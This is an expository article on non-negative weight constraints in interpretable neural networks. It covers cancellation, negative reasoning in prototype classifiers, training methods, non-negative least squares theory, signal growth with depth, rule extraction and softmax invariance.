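# Non-negative weights and additive reasoning in interpretable neural networks

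## What the sign of a weight does, and why some designers forbid negative ones

In a non-negative neural network, every connection weight is zero or positive. Ordinary networks have weights of both signs, so some connections raise a result and others lower it, and training determines which. Some designers forbid negative weights, mostly in the hope that people will find the model easier to follow. This also limits what the model can compute, so the debate is largely about whether the constraint really makes models easier to understand, and whether that is worth the lost capability.

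### Weights, layers and scores

A network is built from units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant b (the *bias*), and applies an *activation function* φ to the total. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the output is φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The designer picks φ before training, which then adjusts the weights and the bias. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a total z, maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. With both functions, a larger total never gives a smaller output.

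Units that take the same inputs form a *layer*, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without activation functions, any number of layers reduce to a single weighted sum for each output, and a model of that form is *linear*. A linear model's score is easy to break down into terms, one for each feature. A feature is any property of the input for which the model has a number, and its *contribution* to the score is its weight times its value.

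A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class. Logits can be of any size, and *softmax* turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), which describes an image classifier of that name, gives the example scores 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21, which become probabilities of 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29. Multiplying all three scores by ten raises the second probability to 0.98, though the ratios between the scores stay the same. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one class's score lowers the probability of every other class, even in a model where no feature can lower a score.

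### How opposed contributions hide inside a score

A negative weight makes a score fall as the feature rises. Networks normally need some negative weights. In *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) proved that a network with only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions cannot approximate every continuous function, however large it is. Their definition restricts only the connection weights, and biases can take either sign.

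Mixed signs cause trouble even in a linear model with two features. Suppose the model scores photographs for one species of bird. One feature measures the amount of red on the crown and the other the amount on the whole head, each from 0 to 1. The two are closely correlated. Training gave the crown a weight of +5 and the head a weight of −4.9. The last column of the table shows an alternative model with weights of 0.1 and 0.

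| Crown | Head | Crown's contribution | Head's contribution | Score | Score with weights 0.1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.00 | −3.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.00 | −3.43 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.50 | −3.92 | −0.42 | 0.07 |

A reader who saw only the top row's score of 0.08 would conclude that red plumage hardly matters to the model, while one who saw only the crown's contribution would conclude that it is decisive. The score is small because of *cancellation*, in which positive and negative contributions offset each other in the sum and the total hides them. Cancellation can also make the score unstable. In the lower rows, a difference of 0.1 between two nearly identical measurements is enough to multiply the score by seven or make it negative.

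Correlated features can lead to weights like these. If crown and head always had the same value in the training photographs, any two weights that sum to 0.1 would give the same scores there, whether +5 and −4.9 or +50 and −49.9, so the data could not determine which pair was right. Forbidding negative weights leaves only pairs in which each weight lies between 0 and 0.1. If the inputs are also never negative, no contribution can exceed the score, as the crown's does in the top row of the table, where it is 5,000 percent of the total. It then makes sense to say that a feature supplied 60 percent of the score.

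Cancellation can be useful, though, rather than an accident of training. If the small difference between crown and head is what distinguishes the species, then +5 and −4.9 measure it well, and the model with non-negative weights loses that information.

More layers make the signs harder to follow. If an input has a weight of −2 into a hidden unit, and that unit has a weight of −3 into the score, raising the input by 1 raises the score by 6 as long as the unit stays active. A second path through another active unit, with weights of +2 and −3, cancels that increase. A single weight therefore doesn't show whether raising its input will raise or lower the score. In the lecture abstract *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, Zurada attributes the opacity of networks with hidden layers to "convoluted mappings and cancellations of terms".

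If every weight is non-negative, every path pushes upwards, but the size of one input's effect can still depend on the other inputs. For example, a ReLU unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 outputs 0 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 0.5 when both are 1, so neither input's contribution can be stated without knowing the other input. Non-negative weights therefore do not make a model additive. An *additive model* has a score that is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and each term may be positive or negative. An *additive-only model* is the narrower case of a linear model with non-negative weights and inputs, in which no feature can lower the score.

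### From parts of faces to classifiers

The suspicion that subtraction makes learned features hard to read goes back to 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published a version of non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a table of non-negative data as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. For photographs of faces, one of the smaller tables holds a set of basis images and the other holds how much of each image goes into each face. Principal component analysis, a standard alternative, allows both signs, so it represents each face as a mixture of distorted whole faces that partly cancel one another. Lee and Seung argued that this cancellation is why many of those images have no evident meaning. Without negative entries, the basis images can only be added together, which fits the everyday notion of assembling a whole from parts.

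Lee and Seung's argument was about building data from parts, where a nose does not subtract from a mouth. In classification, a feature of a photograph may well count against the bird being a sparrow. Lee and Seung also noted that a neural network inferring the parts from a picture would need inhibitory connections, the biological counterpart of negative weights, even though the parts only add. So the case for additive parts does not automatically apply to classifiers.

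In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) applied non-negative weights to classifiers. They started from the premise that people can understand a complex structure if they can relate it to simpler, separate concepts. Decision trees and rule learners produce flat models with no intermediate concepts. Neural networks do build intermediate concepts, in successive layers, but in a form that is hard to read. Chorowski and Zurada proposed keeping the layers and constraining the units' weights to be non-negative, and tried this on handwritten digits and Reuters news stories.

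A later example shows the kind of reading they had in mind. In *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, Ayinde and Zurada (2018) trained a small network with mostly non-negative weights to tell the digits 1, 2 and 6 apart, and followed an image of a 2 through its two hidden layers of ten units each. Two units dominated the first layer. Four dominated the second because they had the strongest connections to those two. The strongest connections from these four led to the output for "2", which received a probability of 99.62 percent. Reading a network this way, from active units along strong connections, works only if opposing connections do not cancel the effect further on.

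### Two meanings of "negative reasoning"

A designer who bans negative weights has to decide how to handle evidence against a class. Researchers discuss this under the name "negative reasoning", but they do not agree on what the phrase means, as Saralajew, Rana and colleagues point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*.

A negative weight can mean *counter-evidence from presence*, where the model finds a feature and the feature lowers the score of a class. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that works this way at the start of its training. It compares patches of a photograph with *prototypes*, which are learned patterns such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Each prototype begins with a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other, so a patch that resembles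 the head of a Brewer's sparrow lowers the score for clay-colored sparrow. Later in training, Chen and colleagues push the negative weights towards zero so that the model relies less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

The other usage means *evidence from absence*, where the model's failure to find a feature raises the score of a class. In Classification-By-Components, which Saralajew and colleagues extend, a pattern can support a class by being missing from the image, and they reserve the term "negative reasoning" for this case. The survey *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes a further variant, a descendant of ProtoPNet named NP-ProtoPNet. This model rejects classes whose patterns it cannot find, so it reaches its answer partly by elimination. According to the survey, it can rely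 mainly on these rejections when it has high confidence that an image does not look like classes A, B or C and only mild confidence that it looks like D.

Suppose a species never has a wing bar, and let x run from 0 (no wing bar in the photograph) to 1 (a clear one). Counter-evidence from presence could be a contribution of −2x, which is −2 for a bird with the bar and 0 for a bird without. Evidence from absence could be 2(1 − x), which is 0 with the bar and +2 without. Under both formulas, the bird without the bar scores two points higher. But a photograph of a bare wall, which also has no wing bar, gets 0 points under the first formula and 2 under the second. That difference matters for a model such as PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues designed to abstain when it finds no relevant prototype in an image.

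An additive-only model whose only information about wing bars is x cannot count their presence against a class or their absence in its favor. If the designer also supplies 1 − x as an input, the model can use absence as evidence without any negative weights. The difference between these two kinds of evidence also matters when reading claims about psychology. Saralajew and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues the view that negative reasoning does not come naturally to people, yet they cite findings from cognitive science as the inspiration for their own use of it. The first position concerns a penalty for something present and the second concerns support from something missing, so evidence for one does not refute the other.

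### The claims behind the constraint

The case for non-negative weights in interpretable models rests on three claims:

1. The constraint makes the features that a network learns clearer to people.
2. If the model is also linear and its inputs are non-negative, computing a score reduces to adding up contributions that are never negative.
3. Adding up evidence is how people reason.

Only experiments can show whether forbidding negative weights makes the features clearer. Ayinde and Zurada report a "more understandable structure" with a very small loss of accuracy, but a structure can look tidier to its designers without being easier for others to use.

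The claim about addition is true by definition, but how much of a working system it covers is an open question. In PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues require the weights of the final linear layer to be non-negative. This layer multiplies the strength of each prototype by its weight and adds the results, like a person totalling a scoring sheet. But an ordinary image network first computes how strongly each prototype is present, and that network is no more additive than any other. Saralajew and colleagues therefore concede that models built this way are at best "partially interpretable".

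Authors tend to assert in passing that additive reasoning suits the way people think. Zurada describes the features that non-negative matrix factorization finds as "additive and hence interpretable for humans", as if interpretability followed from additivity. Nauta and colleagues appeal to recognition-by-components, a theory that people recognize objects by dividing them into parts, but it is a further assumption that people then score the parts and add up the scores. Chen and colleagues say their model agrees with the way humans *describe* their own thinking, which is a more careful claim, since people's accounts of how they reached a judgement may differ from how they reached it.

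Even if people do add up evidence, they may not add only positive amounts. Someone weighing pros and cons is reasoning additively, but the cons count as negative amounts. ProtoPNet began with negative weights, and Chen and colleagues still presented it as reasoning much as ornithologists and physicians would explain a difficult case.

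## How weights are kept non-negative in training, and why many become zero

Networks learn by gradient descent. A *loss* measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and the *gradient* g of a weight w is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises. Each training step replaces w with w − ηg, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. This rule can make a weight negative. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.03 and a gradient of 0.5 give a new weight of −0.02. Designers can correct negative weights after each step, define each weight as a function whose output is never negative, or add a penalty for negative weights to the loss. The choice affects how many weights end at exactly zero and what a zero weight means.

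### Clipping after each update

The simplest method sets every negative weight to zero after each step, so the −0.02 above becomes 0. This is called *projected gradient descent* because it moves the weights to the nearest permitted values. A weight set to zero can become positive again. For example, if its gradient is −0.2 at the next step, it rises to 0.02.

Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) trained input-convex networks this way in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*. These networks compute a convex (bowl-shaped) function of their input, which requires non-negative weights in every layer after the first.

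Clipping has two practical drawbacks. Networks usually start from random weights spread evenly around zero, so the first clip would set about half of them to zero unless the designer makes them positive beforehand. Common optimizers such as Adam also update weights using a running average of past gradients, which clipping does not reset, so a weight at zero can stay there for some steps after the current gradient would increase it.

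### Writing the weight as a function

In a *reparameterization*, training adjusts an unrestricted number v, and the network uses the weight w = f(v), where f is never negative. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to v is the gradient with respect to w times the slope of f. The slope scales both the step in v and the resulting change in w, so under plain gradient descent with small steps, w changes by the squared slope times the step an ordinary weight would take. The table gives the squared slope for a weight of 0.01.

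| Weight used by the network | Slope of f | Step at w = 0.01, relative to an ordinary weight | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(v) | 1 if v is positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | Yes, but permanent |
| Absolute value of v | 1 or −1 | 1 | Only by coincidence |
| v² | 2v | 0.04 | Approached, rarely reached |
| e^v | e^v | 0.0001 | Never |
| Sigmoid(v) times a scale of 1 | w(1 − w) | About 0.0001 | Never |

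Both ReLU and clipping replace negative values with zero, but a weight can get stuck at zero with ReLU. Once v falls below zero, say to −0.02, the weight and the slope are both 0, so v stops moving even if a positive weight would now reduce the loss. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues rejected ReLU for this reason in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, when they designed a layer whose non-negative weights translate into logical rules. Starting every v above zero ensures that no weight is stuck when training begins, but weights can still get stuck later.

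*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes absolute value and squaring as the typical choices. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses the absolute value, which has no dead region but tends to make weights oscillate near zero instead of settling there. In the example above, v goes from 0.03 to −0.02, which makes the weight 0.02. The slope of |v| is now −1, so the same gradient moves v back to 0.03. The weight keeps alternating between 0.03 and 0.02 until the learning rate falls, although the best permitted value is 0.

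Squaring, which *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses, sets each weight w to v², where v is the trained number. Each step multiplies v by 1 − 2ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient with respect to w, so a weight shrinks more slowly as it approaches zero and a small weight grows slowly at first. Suppose two weights start at 0.000001 with constant gradients of −1 and −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01. After 300 steps the first is about 0.14 and the second about 0.0004, a difference of several hundredfold from a twofold difference in gradient. The features whose weights grow fastest account for the data while the other weights are still near zero. This is the intuition behind a result that *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) reviews: in linear models, product parameterizations with tiny starting values act like an *L1 penalty*, which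 is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A designer can also add an L1 penalty explicitly by penalizing the squares of the trained numbers, since v² = w.

The exponential can make a weight ever smaller but never zero, and small weights barely change during training. Hoedt and Klambauer compared it with clipping on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The exponential did worse, mostly because of the starting values. With standard ones, the best exponential network classified 48.4 percent of the photographs correctly and the best clipped network 54.7 percent. With starting values designed for non-negative weights, the figures were 55.1 and 55.6 percent, close to the 55.9 percent of an unconstrained network.

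Ragno and colleagues keep each weight non-negative by computing it as a sigmoid multiplied by an exponential. The sigmoid is a gate between 0 and 1 for each connection, and the exponential is a scale shared by all connections into the same output. The scale lets weights exceed 1, while an L1 penalty on the gates pushes unneeded connections towards zero. The gates never reach exactly zero, so producing a short list of features still requires choosing a cutoff.

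### Charging for negative weights

A penalty leaves the weights free and makes negative ones costly. Ayinde and Zurada used one to train autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. To the reconstruction error and a term that keeps most hidden units inactive, they added a charge for each weight:

f(w) = α₁|w| + (α₂/2)w² if w is negative, and f(w) = 0 otherwise.

An earlier version had only the squared part, and many weights stayed slightly negative. This part pushes a negative weight upwards with a force of α₂|w|, which fades as the weight nears zero. If the data push downwards with a constant force c, the two forces balance at w = −c/α₂. With Ayinde and Zurada's α₂ of 0.003 and a downward force of 0.0002, the weight settles at about −0.067. The absolute-value part pushes upwards with the same force α₁ at any distance from zero. Their α₁ of 0.0003 is greater than the downward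 force of 0.0002, so the weight would rise to zero.

In practice their penalty is gentler than this. The absolute value has a corner at zero that can make training unstable, so Ayinde and Zurada replaced it with a smooth curve for weights within 0.1 of zero. Inside that range the force from the first part of the penalty is α₁|w|/0.1, or 0.003|w|, which equals the force from the squared part. The combined force is therefore twice that of the squared part alone, and the weight in the example settles at −0.033 instead of −0.067. This fits their report that "most" weights are non-negative. A few small negative weights may be harmless, but the network's designer can't then guarantee that no contribution is negative. Setting those weights to zero after training would restore that guarantee but change the outputs.

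### Why the best permitted weight is often zero

Zeros appear even when the loss has no term that favors them. In a model with one weight, the squared error is a parabola. If its minimum is at a negative weight, the best permitted weight is 0, whether the minimum is at −0.01 or −50. Without the constraint, the fitted weight would almost never be exactly 0.

With several features, the problem is *non-negative least squares*: find the non-negative weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Write rᵢ for the error left on example i (the target minus the prediction) and xᵢⱼ for the value of feature j on that example. Let cⱼ be the sum of xᵢⱼrᵢ over all examples, which measures how well feature j matches what the model has yet to explain. Raising wⱼ by a tiny amount δ changes half the squared error by −cⱼδ. At the best solution, three conditions hold for every feature:

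- wⱼ ≥ 0
- cⱼ ≤ 0
- wⱼcⱼ = 0

Training can move a positive weight up or down, so the weight is stable only if neither direction improves the fit, which requires cⱼ to be 0. A zero weight can only increase, so it is stable as long as increasing it doesn't improve the fit, which also allows cⱼ to be negative. A feature with a zero weight could therefore improve the fit only through a negative weight, if at all.

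Such a feature can still be a good predictor. Take the crown and head measurements from the bird example, scaled so that the sum of squares of each is 1. Suppose the sum of their products is 0.9, and the products with the target sum to 1 for the crown and 0.8 for the head. Ordinary least squares gives weights of about 1.47 for the crown and −0.53 for the head. Under the constraint, the weights are 1 and 0. The crown's weight of 1 contributes 0.9 to the head's match with the target, more than the actual 0.8, so c for the head is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. On its own, the head would have a weight of 0.8, but the crown makes it redundant. A suppressor, a feature that helps only by cancelling noise in another, gets a weight of zero in the same way.

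In a network with several layers, these conditions (with −cⱼ replaced by the gradient) hold at any local minimum of the loss, though they no longer identify the best solution overall. They also hold when clipped training has converged, so a small increase in a zero weight would not reduce the loss. Under ReLU or squaring, a weight can be stuck at zero because the slope of f is 0 there, even though increasing it might reduce the loss.

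### When the constraint does the work of a penalty

The number of weights that become zero depends on the data. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) begins with a case where the constraint works poorly, in which the target is pure noise and the features are orthogonal (the products of any two features' values sum to zero across the data). Each weight then depends only on its own feature's chance correlation with the noise. About half of these correlations are negative, and the corresponding weights become exactly zero. The other half are positive and produce positive weights that fit noise, so a model with 500 useless features would keep about 250 of them.

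This changes when features tend to be large together. If each feature is scaled so that its mean square is 1, and the average product of any two features is at least a positive number ρ, then for non-negative weights the mean square of the predictions is at least ρ times the square of the sum of the weights. Large weights therefore produce large predictions, because no feature can offset another as the head could offset the crown in the bird example. Under the constraint, fitting the data already limits the total weight, much as an L1 penalty would.

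Slawski and Hein call such data *self-regularizing*. The condition is that, for all non-negative weights that sum to 1, the mean square of the predictions stays above a fixed positive number, however many features there are. The smallest possible mean square is 0.501 for 500 features whose pairwise average products all equal 0.5, and 0.002 for 500 orthogonal features. They proved that, under this condition, the prediction error of non-negative least squares shrinks at a rate comparable to that of the lasso, the standard method with an L1 penalty, even if the features far outnumber the examples. Non-negative least squares has no penalty strength to tune, but the lasso's guarantee does not require this condition.

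The average products in this theory are calculated from raw feature values, without subtracting each feature's mean. Independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average product of 0.75 after scaling, although their ordinary correlation is 0. Subtracting the means, a routine step in preparing data, reduces the products to about 0 and removes the effect. With random features centered on zero and more than twice as many features as examples, the model can very probably fit any target perfectly despite the non-negativity constraint.

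Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, reached similar conclusions independently and asked how close the fitted weights come to the true ones. He assumed a lower bound ν on the same measure, a further condition φ that the lasso also needs, and true weights that are either zero or large enough to detect. With high probability, the absolute errors in the weights then add up to at most

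K(5/ν + 4/√φ) · sσ/√n,

where s is the number of features that truly matter, σ the noise level and n the number of examples. K grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. A small ν makes the bound useless, which is how the requirement on the data enters.

In the theorem, Meinshausen proves only that the s largest weights belong to the right features if the true weights are large enough. He expects some irrelevant features to keep small positive weights instead of getting zeros. His test case was finding leaks in a distribution network from measurements at its end points, where losses can only add up. In one example, 22 measurements were enough to locate two faulty nodes among 78. Across 1,000 simulated networks, also capping the sum of the weights generally made the results worse.

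These theorems cover a single linear layer with fixed features, so they apply most directly to additive-only models. Image prototypes are non-negative, but two prototypes that rarely appear in the same image have an average product near zero. The non-negativity constraint alone may then set few weights to zero, so there is a clearer reason to add an explicit penalty like that of Ragno and colleagues.

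### Why signals grow with depth

Non-negative weights can also make the signal in a deep network grow rapidly from layer to layer, because no products cancel. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a common starting range for that many inputs. The positive and negative products largely offset each other, and the total is typically about 0.6 in size. If each weight is replaced by its absolute value, the average weight is 0.05 and the total is about 100 × 0.05 = 5. If every layer has 100 such units with ReLU and no biases, the next layer receives inputs of about 5 and produces outputs of about 25. After ten layers, the signal is about 5¹⁰ times its original size, or almost ten million times.

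Exponential weights are worse because, as *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) points out, the weights e^v have a positive average even if the numbers v average zero. When v is close to zero, each weight is close to 1, so a layer with 100 inputs multiplies the signal by about 100.

The outputs of sigmoid units cannot explode because they stay below 1, but the units stop learning. If 100 sigmoid units each output 0.5, a unit in the next layer with an average weight of 0.05 receives a total input of 2.5. The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.07, compared with 0.25 at its steepest, and one layer later it is about 0.01. Gradients are multiplied by these slopes as they travel back to the early layers, so they become very small.

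Sartor and colleagues measured both effects in networks with 128 units per layer, averaging over 20 random starts. The figures are average gradients before training.

| Network | 4 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Activation switch | 0.010 | 1.259 |

Starting with smaller weights solves only part of the problem. An average weight of 0.01 would keep the signal from 100 equal inputs constant, but Hoedt and Klambauer showed that units that all add up the same inputs with positive weights rise and fall together. The units become more alike with each layer, until a wide layer carries little more information than a single unit. To prevent this, Hoedt and Klambauer start most weights near zero, make a few much larger, and offset the positive sum with a negative bias. For 100 inputs,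 their formulas give an average weight of 0.018, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bias of −0.74.

With these starting values, clipped networks with five hidden layers learned CIFAR-10 about as well as unconstrained ones, while those with standard values stalled. Changing only the biases sped up early learning, but the networks still stalled at the same level, which suggests that the similarity between units was the main obstacle. Even in theory, the starting values only partly solve this problem, because in layers of more than about 17 units the similarity still increases with depth. *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025) applies the initialization method to the design of electricity grids, and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* uses it for exponential weights.

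In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split existing networks into two streams with non-negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. They shift both streams by the same amount whenever the values grow too large, which keeps each stream from exploding and leaves the difference unchanged.

Sartor and colleagues' activation switch, listed in the table, changes the activation function instead and lets weights take either sign. A positive weight multiplies φ(x), and a negative weight multiplies φ(−x). Since φ(−x) falls as x rises, its product with a negative weight rises, so the output still never falls when an input increases. The gradients grew more than a hundredfold between four and ten layers but stayed in a workable range. With ReLU, however, negative weights add negative terms to the sum, so terms can again cancel each other.

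Normalization has a similar drawback. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) keeps deep non-negative networks stable by subtracting the mean from the inputs of each hidden layer and rescaling them. Any input below its mean then becomes negative and makes a negative contribution, even though every weight is positive.

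## When the model is linear: every step an addition

Non-negative weights are easiest to justify in additive-only models, because no feature can lower a score and anyone can check the arithmetic. But these guarantees depend on conditions that are easy to overlook, and some of the guarantees come from additivity rather than from the sign of the weights.

### One matrix in place of several layers

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score, and no biases or activation functions. The hidden units compute h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 3x₂, and the score is h₁ + 2h₂. Substituting gives 2x₁ + 7x₂. The 7 is a sum over the two paths from x₂ to the score, 1 × 1 through the first hidden unit and 3 × 2 through the second. In general, the weights of a layer form a matrix, and a stack of linear layers W₁, W₂, …, W_L gives the same outputs as the single matrix

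M = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁.

The entry of M for one input and one class is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. Any biases in the hidden layers combine into one constant per class.

Linear layers collapse like this whatever the signs of their weights. With mixed signs, though, paths can cancel, so an entry of 0 in M can hide large effects on the hidden units. When all weights are non-negative, an entry is 0 only if every path contains a zero weight. Each path then supplies a definite share of the contribution. In the example above, the second hidden unit accounts for 6 of the 7 points that x₂ = 1 adds, and deleting it cannot raise the score.

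When a network's inputs and weights are non-negative, ReLU between the layers can make it nonlinear only if some bias is negative. Otherwise every total is non-negative and ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the network is still linear.

### What the inputs and outputs must satisfy

Centering the inputs brings subtraction back, as it does in deep networks, because values below the average become negative. In a linear model, though, the bias can absorb the shift. With a weight of 2 and an average of 0.5, the contribution 2(x − 0.5) equals 2x − 1, so the contribution can be written as 2x if the bias is lowered by 1. A designer who centers the data for training can therefore still report non-negative contributions on the original scale, as long as the original values are never negative.

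Coding yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 causes the same problem. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an applicant offered a loan at 8 percent interest. The weights are −0.03 for a low debt ratio and −0.11 for a credit history of at least ten years. The applicant has the low debt ratio (+1) but not the long history (−1), so the contributions are −3 and +11 percentage points. They partly cancel even though both weights are negative, and the same would happen if both weights were positive.

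A model can use nonlinear steps to compute each contribution and still be additive, as long as no nonlinear step follows their sum. *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State-Niche Correlation* (2026) makes this point about a model of how cells influence their neighbors. A complicated network computes each influence, but the prediction is a plain sum of the influences, so each one is a true contribution. If a nonlinear function followed the sum, the separate terms would in general lose that meaning. Even a final sigmoid has this effect, because contributions that add up in the score don't add up in the probability. Starting from a score of 0, two contributions of 1 each raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88.

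### Sets of features that settle a decision

Suppose an additive-only model accepts an input when its score, the bias b plus the features' contributions, is above zero. The contributions must then total more than −b, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. If a subset of the features contributes more than −b, the model accepts the input whatever the other features are, because they can only add to the total. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) calls such a subset a *sufficient reason*, because holding its features at their current values guarantees the prediction.

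Models with negative weights also have sufficient sets, but they are more awkward to state. Suppose three features, each present (1) or absent (0), have weights of 5, 2 and 2, and the bias is −2.5. The presence of feature 1 is sufficient, since 5 exceeds 2.5. If we add a fourth feature with a weight of −4, feature 1 is no longer sufficient, because 5 − 4 is only 1. The explanation must also include either the absence of feature 4 or the presence of a second supporting feature (5 + 2 − 4 = 3). Without negative weights, a list of present features is always enough to explain an acceptance.

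The three-feature model rejects an input only if feature 1 and at least one of the other two features are absent. In an additive-only model, a feature that is present cannot count against a class, so missing features always explain why an input was rejected.

Sufficient sets can also be long. If twenty features each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 9.5, every sufficient set contains at least ten features. Koriche and colleagues consider such explanations too long for people in many practical cases, so they relax the guarantee. In their illustration, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, but only 2 percent of applicants who match on income and debt ratio alone would get a different decision. The relaxed guarantee depends on which applicants the model is likely to be used on, whereas the strict guarantee holds for every possible input.

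### Turning a layer into rules

Ragno and colleagues designed their Transparent Explainable Logic Layer, or TELL, to make sufficient sets readable from the weights. Each output has its own bias and sigmoid, and the layer accepts a class when the sigmoid exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the score exceeds zero. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a walk-through of the method, uses the weights 5, 2 and 2 and the bias −2.5, so the active weights must add up to more than 2.5. Feature 1 is enough alone. Features 2 and 3 contribute only 2 each, but 4 together. The layer is therefore equivalent to the rule "1, or both 2 and 3".

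With the same weights, other biases give other rules:

| Bias | Rule for accepting the class |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | Any one of the three |
| −2.5 | 1, or both 2 and 3 |
| −4.5 | 1 |
| −5.5 | 1 together with 2 or 3 |
| −8.5 | All three |

To extract the rules, a search algorithm sorts the features from the largest weight to the smallest and builds sets in that order, adding only features that come later in the list. As soon as a set's total exceeds the threshold, the algorithm records the set, stops extending it and goes back to try the next alternative. In the example, it records {1} immediately. It then tries {2}, which falls short, and extends it to {2, 3}, which passes. Finally, it tries {3}, which falls short and has no later features to add.

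Stopping early is safe only because no later feature can lower the total. The sorting ensures that every feature in a recorded set is needed. The last feature added has the smallest weight in the set, and the total was too low without it, so removing any feature with a larger weight would also leave the total too low.

In the worst case, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of features. The model with twenty equal weights and a threshold of 9.5 has 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing ten features from twenty, but it can also be described as "at least ten of the twenty". A sum can be a much shorter explanation than the equivalent list of rules, so converting a sum into rules helps only when a few large weights dominate. Ragno and colleagues therefore prune small weights partway through training and continue with the rest.

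They measured *fidelity*, how well the extracted rules agree with the model's own predictions, as an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. The table's comparison is with the best other rule-producing neural network they tested on each data set.

| Task | TELL's accuracy (%) | TELL's fidelity (%) | Best rival's fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of intensive-care patients | 79.28 | 96.15 | 91.15 |
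| Democracy indices of countries | 92.50 | 97.56 | 97.49 |
| Even or odd handwritten digits | 99.85 | 99.98 | 99.90 |
| 200 bird species | 92.39 | 97.99 | 97.56 |

Fidelity reached 100 percent when Ragno and colleagues checked each output against its own rule. It is lower in the table because the model there has to choose between classes, and an input may satisfy the rules for several classes or for none. The model beats the best rival by five points on the hospital data and by less than half a point elsewhere. But the best rival differed between datasets, and some of the others fell far behind. One had 41 percent fidelity on the digits despite almost 100 percent accuracy.

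The guarantee is weaker for inputs that are not simply present or absent. TELL first passes each such input through a steep sigmoid with a learned threshold, and a term in the loss pushes the results towards 0 or 1. Suppose features 2 and 3 both come out at 0.6. Both count as present, so the rule is satisfied, but they contribute only 1.2 each, and their total of 2.4 is below the threshold of 2.5. In a test with a known rule, TELL recovered the structure and learned thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70, close to the true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. On 768 prototype scores from PIP-Net, the image classifier described earlier, its fidelity was 95.22 percent and extracting the rules took about a minute. Its accuracy was 82.26 percent, compared with 84.78 percent for PIP-Net's own final layer.

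### Why softmax can undo the constraint

Ragno and colleagues avoid softmax because their proof does not cover it. Softmax depends only on how the class scores compare, so a set of features can push one class's score past any threshold while the remaining features push another class's score even higher.

Softmax also deprives the constraint of its force. Suppose a feature has weights of 2, −1 and 0 for three classes. Adding 1 to all three gives 3, 0 and 1. When the feature has the value x, every class's score rises by x, so softmax multiplies each exponential by e^x. The same factor appears in the sum below the line and cancels:

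e^(s+x) / (e^(s₁+x) + e^(s₂+x) + e^(s₃+x)) = e^s / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃).

If the feature is present with x = 1 and nothing else affects the scores, either set of weights gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents select tools, gives the converse as a lemma. Two lists of scores give the same probabilities only if adding the same constant to every score in one list produces the other.

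A designer can repeat this for every feature by subtracting the feature's lowest weight across the classes from all its weights. This makes every weight in any linear softmax classifier non-negative without changing its probabilities, so non-negativity alone doesn't limit what these classifiers can predict. The evidence against the second class remains, but as support for the other classes.

The shift also makes single weights easy to misread, because a feature can have a positive weight for a class it makes less likely. In the shifted version, the feature has a weight of +1 for the third class, yet it lowers that class's probability to 0.11, from the one third that each of the three classes would have without it. Under softmax, only the differences between a feature's weights for different classes have a fixed meaning.

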